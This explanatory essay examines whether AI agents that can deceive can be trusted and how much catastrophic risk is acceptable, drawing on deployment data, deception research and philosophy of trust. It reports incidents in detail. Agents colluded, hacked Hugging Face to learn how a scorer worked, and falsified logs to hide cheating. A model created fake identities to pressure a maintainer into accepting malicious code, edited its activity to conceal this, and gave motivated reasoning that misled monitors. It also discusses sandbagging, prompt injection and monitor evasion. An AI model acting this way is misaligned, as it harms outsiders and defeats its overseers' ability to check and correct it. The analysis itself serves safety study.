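# Trusting AI systems that can deceive, and how much risk of catastrophic deception to accept

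## What the question asks and what a reader needs to know first

Advanced AI systems can do long pieces of work with little supervision, and they can also mislead the people who supervise them. Anyone who uses such a system has to decide how much to rely on it. For example, a software company may give its engineers an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The company can require an engineer to approve every command, or it can let the agent act alone. An agent that acts alone finishes more work, but it might also delete a customer database or falsely report that it ran a safety check.

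Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a version of this decision in August 2026 and set out its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, its programming agent, had by default asked users for permission before acting. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans instead sent each command to an automated classifier, which blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users had been approving 97% of the permission requests, which suggested that many of them clicked without reading. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers'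 refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work, though they knew someone was evaluating them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier beats constant human approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also asked for more independent confirmation, which is fair because the product's seller commissioned the tests.

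The company has to decide whether it can come to trust the agent with good reason, what it would have to find out first, and how large a chance of disastrous deception is low enough to accept. A deception is disastrous here if it succeeds and either causes very large harm that is hard to reverse or removes the last protection against such harm. The answers depend on each other, because better evidence about the agent can lower the company's estimate of the danger, and the danger it is willing to tolerate determines how good the evidence must be. An agent that tidies a folder of test files needs little vetting. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where agents may work, and a record good enough for the software company could be far too thin there.

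### How the systems work

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers do not write the rules it follows. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that a model consists of layers of simple processing units, and that numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training uses a vast number of examples from across the internet and gives the model broad knowledge, but no settled habit of answering questions helpfully.

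Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, comes later. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In mathematics and programming the score can come from checking the answer, while for a letter or a piece of advice it comes from human preferences. This matters for deception because when a grader cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, both earn the same score, and training does not favour the sound one.

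Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It differs from ability, since a very able model may be badly aligned, and its skill then makes the consequences worse.

Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a command line, and lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. A chatbot's false statement does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, but an agent can act directly, and the user may learn of the action afterwards from the agent's own summary.

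Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube" and confidently explains why each line fits. This is a mistake rather than a deception, but a reader who did not know the answer would have little basis for spotting it. A reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settles on the coffee bean, and its chain of thought gives that reader more to inspect.

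It also gives a monitor more to inspect. A monitor is a person or program that watches what an agent does and can block an action or call for human review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from AISI, that it is now common to use another language model as the monitor. That model reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The classifier in Claude Code monitors actions.

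Monitors work while a system is in use, whereas developers usually run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, before release. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outside testers sometimes contribute. METR, a research organisation that measures what advanced models can do, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, and the system card includes its summary. METR (2026) states that it worked without pay, had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and relied on some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of the card therefore have more than Anthropic's word, but they still depend on Anthropic for some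 of what METR knew.

### Where things stood in late 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That estimate was out of date within months. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research have also become harder to measure.

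METR's usual measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds about half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. It also doesn't show that anyone should leave the agent alone for that long, since the agent fails about half of tasks that long. Ordinary office work also remains hard for AI models. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's general index of ability.

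Companies are giving AI agents more freedom even though the agents are fallible. Taylor and colleagues describe agents that carry out long, many-step tasks with growing autonomy, and they state that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". They have direct experience of the problem, because agents took unauthorised action against real people during one of AISI's own tests in the summer of 2026. Stokel-Walker described "a heap of deception" in that incident in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts the incident as one of several across the sector.

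### Why "never deceives" is not an available standard

The company could refuse to let the agent act alone until someone shows that it never deceives. Nobody can show this at present.

An engineer can sometimes reason from a conventional program's code to prove that the program will never do a certain thing. A language model has no comparable code to reason from, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of weights set during training. Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

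That leaves testing, and a finite number of tests can only put an upper limit on a failure rate. One of Anthropic's strongest published results concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The probability of no success in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 720 attempts, this stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.4%, so a true rate of one success in 250 attacks would be compatible with zero successes in 720 attempts. But ten runs of one scenario are close to repeats, and counting only the 72 distinct scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%.

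As a general rule, a system that completes *n* trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, all representative of real use. When testing for deception, making the trials representative is harder than running enough of them, because the cases that matter most are those in which a system behaves well until it has something to gain.

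Monitoring catches only some misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but they concede that this method, like every other known method of oversight, lets some go unnoticed. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of them. It still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Adding a second check helps less than one might hope. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, human reviewers stopped only six commands that the classifier had let through, and 110 got past both. Bengio and colleagues conclude more broadly that current techniques reduce AI systems' failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

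One way to bring the risk close to zero is to leave the agent nothing of value to damage. Willison leans toward this approach. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, and he doubts that any classifier could catch, say, a malicious software package that an agent installs because it believes a test requires it. As AISI notes, the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, so limiting access reduces the worst that can happen. But the work that companies most want to hand over tends to need access, and a system that can only write text may still cause harm through people who believe what it writes.

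Anyone who uses such a system therefore accepts some risk, even if nobody has estimated it. The expected number of harmful actions in a year is roughly the number of actions the agent takes, times the share that are dangerous, times the share of dangerous actions that the check misses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent takes a million actions a year and one in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes ten dangerous actions. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a company that relied on human reviewers would be accepting between eight and nine harmful actions a year, and a company that relied on the classifier would be accepting about one.

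Deception makes the calculation less reliable in two ways. First, nobody has a good estimate of how often an agent will attempt something dangerous. Second, an agent that set out to mislead its overseers would favour commands that look harmless, whereas the 89% in the experiment applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It does not say what rate of harm would have been too high to go ahead.

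### What refusing costs

Even if every use of an AI system carries some risk, not using it, or never letting it act alone, has drawbacks too. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, the bundles in which programmers propose changes to code. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because keen adopters may already have been more productive and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value, but some gain is plausible.

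Outside software, more is at stake both in using AI and in refusing to use it. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, which a general refusal would delay or lose. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI expects wide benefits from recent progress but warns that it has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks.

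Refusing to trust an AI system may also fail to make its use safer. A company can require human approval for the system's actions, but its engineers may turn the approval requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. At least one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were driving its engineers to switch the checks off.

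## What counts as deception, and when it is catastrophic

Suppose the software company's agent reports that it ran a safety check when it did not. People who study AI disagree about what else must be true before a false report counts as deception. Some look only for a pattern in the agent's behaviour, whereas the everyday word also implies an intention to mislead. The choice matters to anyone setting a limit on deception, because a company cannot count intentions the way it can count false reports.

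### Definitions by behaviour and by intent

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. A single false statement does not qualify, nor do the errors of a system that aims for accuracy. An agent's false report of a safety check qualifies if the agent makes such reports regularly and the best explanation is that they serve another end, such as scoring well for finished work during training. The definition does not require the agent to have beliefs or goals, since it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have them. Park and colleagues argue that, for managing risk, it is enough that people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human.

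Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a more formal definition in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*. They borrow from research on animal signals, in which a biologist can call a signal deceptive without knowing the animal's mind. A system's signal is deceptive if the receiver responds by forming a belief that differs from the system's own, then takes an action that is reasonable given that belief and brings the system an actual or potential gain.

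Under the condition on *X*, even a true statement can deceive. If an agent wrongly concludes that a test failed and tells the user that it passed, the agent has deceived the user. But this condition also requires the system to have a belief, which the authors had set out to avoid, and their summary refers to false beliefs instead. It is similarly difficult to say what counts as "gain". For a model trained by reward, the obvious candidate is a higher score, but a model in ordinary use usually receives no score.

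On the ordinary account, as Park and colleagues describe it, a person who deceives says something they know is untrue, because they want the listener to believe something false. For the agent to deceive in this sense, it must represent internally that the check did not run, and that representation must help explain why it reported otherwise. This account excludes some cases that the behavioural definition includes. Few people would call it a lie when a language model repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, but Park and colleagues count it as deception because the model's training rewarded imitating text rather than saying what is true.

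Intention still matters for prediction. An agent that writes "all checks passed" out of habit will do so whether or not anyone is looking, so an audit of a random sample will reveal it. An agent that means to mislead may stop during the audit. The company therefore has reason to measure deception by behaviour, which it can observe, and to investigate intent when it needs to know whether the measurements will hold in other settings. The two approaches also overlap, since Park and colleagues require the pattern of behaviour to make sense as a way of promoting some outcome, which is a weak form of purpose.

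### Error, flattery, bluffing and scheming

A model that invents a legal precedent because it lacks the right information has made an error, which researchers call a hallucination. Chen and colleagues distinguish hallucination from deception by whether the system gains from the falsehood. Training can turn hallucination into deception. If graders prefer a confident invention to an admission of ignorance, the model is rewarded for inventing, and the error becomes a systematic way of producing false beliefs.

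Flattery, called sycophancy in the technical literature, is the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. It is deceptive when it leaves the user with a false belief. Agreeing with a user who happens to be right may also mislead, because the user takes the agreement for independent confirmation.

Bluffing meets every behavioural condition and is often harmless. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, made a large bet without the best cards and scared its opponents into folding, but they had agreed to a game in which players bluff. The rules of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, also allow lying, but when Meta's Diplomacy program CICERO deceived another player, it defeated Meta's aim of making it largely honest. Park and colleagues found that CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England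 there. CICERO made the plan before the promise, so a change of mind cannot explain the betrayal.

An agent can conceal something without deceiving anyone, for instance by declining to reveal a password. Concealment becomes deception when it makes an incomplete record look complete. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, misleads testers about what a system can do, and they can't tell from a low score alone whether the system held back. Sandbagging doesn't require anything like a human intention. Park and colleagues cite simple digital agents that learned to "play dead" during a safety test meant to eliminate the variants that copied themselves fastest.

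A system is scheming when it intentionally and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developer or user intends. This definition excludes some deception, such as flattery from a chatbot that isn't covertly pursuing such a goal. It also includes systems that might go for months without saying anything false.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 are somewhat hard to classify using these distinctions. In the first, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's authors estimate that 30–40% of the exercises cannot be solved this way. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*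 (2026) reports their findings.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, was a prototype not intended for release. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

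Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. From reading the paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check their logs and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to make the logs appear legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR found at least 96 logs, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record. All of these falsifications were small, obvious trials of the method. Some agents also wanted to erase evidence already in their logs. METR saw none succeed but could not rule out that some had.

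OpenAI had not set up any such scorer, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags. The agents stated an intention to mislead in their reasoning (one considered creating a "sanitized fake trajectory"), but there was nobody to mislead. Under a definition of deception that requires a receiver with a false belief, this was at most attempted deception. It also fits the definition of scheming, since the agents covertly pursued a passing score that OpenAI did not intend them to get by cheating. But METR found no sign in the reasoning about log tampering that the agents also wanted to fool humans.

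At least one agent did something that might have fooled a human. It used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. METR had delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. One of these agents wrote up the episode without making clear that the behaviour was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies from its AI analysts but was not confident it would have detected them.

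### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In the AISI incident, there was a real person to deceive. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran cybersecurity exercises in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

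In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, AISI had also misdescribed the task so that it seemed to have no legitimate solution. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

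Judged by behaviour, this was plainly an attempt to deceive, but the intent is harder to judge. Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas" and often reasoned that they were simulated parts of the exercise. If it believed the maintainer was simulated too, its conduct would be closer to lying to a video game character, which involves no intent to mislead a person, than to fraud.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. They restarted the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work, replaced the internet with a simulator, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued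 the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the year 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

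Other models showed a similar mismatch between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in this part of the study often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear mismatch remained in just three models.

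Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from a different set of incidents, in which Claude models attacked outside systems during tests that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual results from one of the incidents without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

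Anthropic and AISI differ on several points:

- **How far evidence could stop the model.** During the incident Anthropic studied, Mythos 5 did not stop. When Anthropic later reran parts of it with edited evidence, the model stood down only if that evidence showed unambiguously that the internet was real. In AISI's replication, it carried on despite 16 clarifications. The two scenarios differ, so both results may be correct.
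- **The role of training.** Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic did, and found that biased reasoning occurred during training by reward but did not become more frequent as it went on. It takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage the habit, though it found no definite cause.
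- **Why newer models behaved better.** XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree over whether to credit better training or awareness of being evaluated. In its September assessment, Anthropic favoured training, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not credit training with confidence, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected a test of alignment far more often.

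AISI's caution seems right on this last point. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can reduce bad reasoning, but not that it accounts for the drop in attacks.

Whether Mythos 5 deceived "intentionally" remains unsettled, and for some purposes it does not matter. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident it studied, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. That reasoning would have given the monitor a false belief and helped the model finish its task, whether or not the model meant to mislead a reader.

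### Capability, propensity and opportunity

These incidents happened because the agents were able to deceive, tended to try, and had the chance. Capability is how often a system succeeds when it tries to deceive. Propensity is how often it tries when it has a chance. Opportunity is the number of situations in which a deception could succeed and do harm, and it depends on the system's access and on how closely anyone is watching. Roughly,

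expected successful deceptions = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × successes per attempt.

Chen and colleagues use a related division into incentive, capability and trigger. They also claim that a system with enough incentive and capability inevitably deceives when something triggers it. This claim is hard to test, because one can always say that a system that didn't deceive had too weak an incentive.

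Limits on capability, propensity and opportunity would each restrict something different. A capability limit might restrict any model that can talk a maintainer into accepting bad code in one attempt out of ten. That would cover a skilful model that never tries to deceive anyone, but not a clumsy one that tries a million times. A propensity limit would cover the clumsy model but not the skilful one. A limit on opportunity, such as a ban on internet access, restricts the people who deploy the system. It would have protected the maintainer from Mythos 5 without making the model any more honest. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic likewise argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm.

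Propensity is the hardest of the three to measure cleanly. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they looked at the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
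|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so its score partly measures capability, and a more able model with the same inclinations might score higher. Opus 5.5 more often cited scope or harm, but it is one of the models that may have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it said the results it was seeing were fabricated.

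A model's propensity also depends on the setting. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, whereas in AISI's scenarios they attempted delivery 1% of the time or less. Anyone who sets a limit of, say, 2% would have to specify the scenarios, because the same two models could pass in some and fail in others.

### When a deception is catastrophic

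A deception is catastrophic if it meets three conditions. First, the system's behaviour gives a person or institution a false belief. Second, the belief leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, that decision leads to severe harm, or removes the last protection against it, in a way that correcting the belief later cannot undo. How severe the harm must be is a matter of choice, and statutes on catastrophic risk generally set the threshold by the number of deaths or the amount of financial damage.

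A model might deliberately perform badly in tests of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If its developer concludes that it cannot and publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A developer that kept the same model on its own servers could withdraw access after discovering the deception, perhaps before anyone was harmed. The two cases differ only in the decision the developer made after being deceived. This is why Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

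The definition leaves out some disasters. An agent that destroys a hospital's records through an honest mistake may do terrible harm, but better lie detection would not have prevented it. The definition also excludes cases where a model deceives its testers but the developer would have published the weights regardless of the test results, because the decision did not depend on the deception.

Neither July incident was catastrophic. The agents got into Hugging Face by breaking in, and the false records they hoped to create changed nobody's decision. Mythos 5's deception was closer to the catastrophic kind, because it used fake identities to seek a maintainer's approval for malicious code in software other people use. Whether severe harm would have followed depends on who would have installed the software and what they had to lose. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure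 and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

Some deceptions have no single decision behind them. A model that helps with safety research could do slightly worse than it can on thousands of tasks, and its developer might gradually come to rely on safeguards that don't work. Anthropic treats this "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat. The condition about a decision therefore has to cover a long series of decisions, each too small to attract a review.

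### Why one rate of lying is not enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent gives a false report in one task out of 100, and each false report costs $50 to fix. Another gives a false report in one task out of ten million, but each one causes a loss of $10 billion. The second agent is truthful 99.99999% of the time and would rank as more honest, but its expected cost is $1,000 per task, against 50 cents for the first.

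The difference is easy to miss in testing. In 1,000 representative tasks, the first agent would produce about ten false reports, while the second would have a 99.99% chance of producing none. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 30 million tasks without a failure to show that the second agent's rate was below one in ten million. The zero rate for Opus 5.5 in AISI's scenarios comes from 300 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 1% even in those scenarios.

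A developer also cannot safely infer the rate of disastrous lies from the rate of small ones. Small lies may come from a habit of overstating finished work, which extra training could reduce. A disastrous lie might come from a system that tells the truth when little is at stake and deceives only when it has a great deal to gain. Such a system would tell few small lies from the start, and reducing that number further would not make a disastrous lie less likely.

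## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose the software company audits its agent for six months and finds almost no false reports. It can reasonably expect accurate reports next month, at least on similar work. But an agent that reports accurately out of settled habit could have the same record as one that does so because it expects an audit. Many philosophers think that trust depends on why the other party behaves well, so a good record does not settle whether the company should trust its agent. Some also think that people cannot trust a machine and can only rely on it, as they rely on a lift.

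### What trust adds to reliance

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant slept in one day, his neighbours might feel disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will, as trust requires. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but not expected ill will. People can also still rely on others they no longer trust. A shopper who no longer trusts strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still count on their fear of the security guards.

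Baier adds that we trust someone with something in particular and give them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his motives.

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust by interests. I trust you, he wrote in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), because I think you value our relationship and therefore have your own reason to take my interests seriously (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". A garage that depends on repeat customers can be trustworthy in this sense without liking them. But Hardin did not count every incentive. According to Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (2004), he denied that trust applies when one person holds a gun to another's head, because the gunman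 can be nearly certain of the other's interests.

Katherine Hawley defines trust without appealing to motives. On her definition, which *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes and then criticises, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. You might come to rely on the leftovers, but it would be odd to speak of trust, because the colleague never undertook to feed you. Similarly, nobody blames a shelf for collapsing, because it has broken no commitment. Hawley also uses commitment to explain distrust and betrayal, as Lewendon-Evans notes in a review of her book *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019).

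Onora O'Neill thinks that people worry too much about trust and too little about trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that more trust is a poor aim, since the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy but not others, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

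Whether the company can trust its agent or only rely on it depends on which account it uses. Baier would ask whether the agent has good will, and Hardin would ask whether it values its relationship with the company. For Hawley, the question is whether an agent that writes "I'll run the tests first" has made a commitment or only produced a sentence that looks like one. The company can apply O'Neill's three tests without answering these questions, provided it uses "honest" to describe how the agent behaves.

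### The case for reliance only

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) rejects this proposal. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. That is enough for trust on a "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction that the other party will perform, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. These employees could predict his conduct perfectly and still not trust him.

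Ryan argues that trust also requires good will or a commitment to the person who trusts. An AI system has no good will because it feels nothing about the people who rely on it, and it has no commitment in the relevant sense because nobody can properly hold it responsible. When it fails, it can disappoint its users but not betray them, since only full moral agents can betray anyone.

He also has a practical worry that if customers come to think of the technology as trustworthy, its makers may try to shift the blame onto it when something goes wrong. He would rather people relied on the system and trusted the company. The worry is reasonable, but it does not show that trust in the system is impossible. A hospital can be liable for the mistakes of a surgeon whom patients also trust. It is also not obvious that a company is a better object of trust. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports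 that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all.

Ryan's argument is also partly dated, because it covers only "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and assumes that such a system follows criteria its designers put in. Neither description fits an agent that handles many kinds of work and whose developers did not write its rules. But his point about feeling does not depend on either, and nobody has shown that current models feel anything.

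In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi and colleagues avoid the question of what a machine feels by asking whether trust is warranted in a particular contract, meaning something specific that the user expects the system to do. The company might trust its agent to report truthfully whether the tests ran without trusting it to decide which tests matter. This trust is warranted only if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract, and not from, say, its confident manner. Jacovi and colleagues count as AI any automation to which the user attributes intent. Ryan discusses a similar idea, that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines they treat as social beings, and calls it misplaced trust. His objection has less force against trust in a contract, because a user who is wrong about the system's mind can still be right that it will do what they expect.

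Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer another reply: an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. This explains the thought that an agent ought to report truthfully. But it would also seem to make a good lift trustworthy, and Ryan would call the lift only reliable.

Contracts are harder to write when the system has discretion. The company uses an agent partly because it cannot list in advance everything the agent should and should not do. Baier says that normal people pick up cues to the limits of what they have been entrusted with. Most human contractors would know to leave outsiders alone without being told. But in AISI's replication, an explicit instruction restrained Mythos 5 far more than the facts did, though a person would have inferred the same limit from those facts.

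### When a failure resembles betrayal

A lift's failures depend on wear, load and maintenance, not on whether anyone is looking, so an inspector who finds the cable sound has learned something about how the lift will behave tomorrow. A system that deceives strategically adjusts its behaviour to the people relying on it, including what they know and whether they will check. The OpenAI agents tried to make their logs look legitimate because they expected a scorer to read them. To predict this behaviour, an engineer has to ask what the agent is pursuing and what it expects its overseers to notice. Kant's neighbours, who set their watches by him, would have had a similar problem if he had known this and had stood to gain by making them late.

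This weakens the view that people can only rely on AI. Reliance in the strict sense ignores motives, and a prediction that ignores the agent's motives is likely to be wrong here. The company needs a view of the agent's aims before it can sensibly depend on the agent. If trust is reliance that rests on such a view and leaves one open to harm, the company can trust its agent or decline to. But none of this shows that the agent does wrong when it deceives, so Ryan could accept everything about strategic deception and still deny that a machine can betray anyone.

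*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* calls a breach of trust between people a betrayal only when it occurs in a joint venture that depends on loyalty. A journal editor may feel let down by an author who misses a deadline, but betrayed by one who sends the promised article to a rival journal. An AI agent that forgets a safety check resembles the late author, while a scheming agent is closer to the disloyal one. The two failures need different remedies, because a reminder might correct the forgetful agent but could teach the scheming one what to hide.

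Hinchman points out in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that someone can do exactly what you trusted them to do and still betray your trust, for example by doing it only under coercion. Similarly, a company's AI agent might run every safety check only because a monitor would catch any omission. The agent would never disappoint the company, which might not discover that its trust was misplaced until the monitor went offline.

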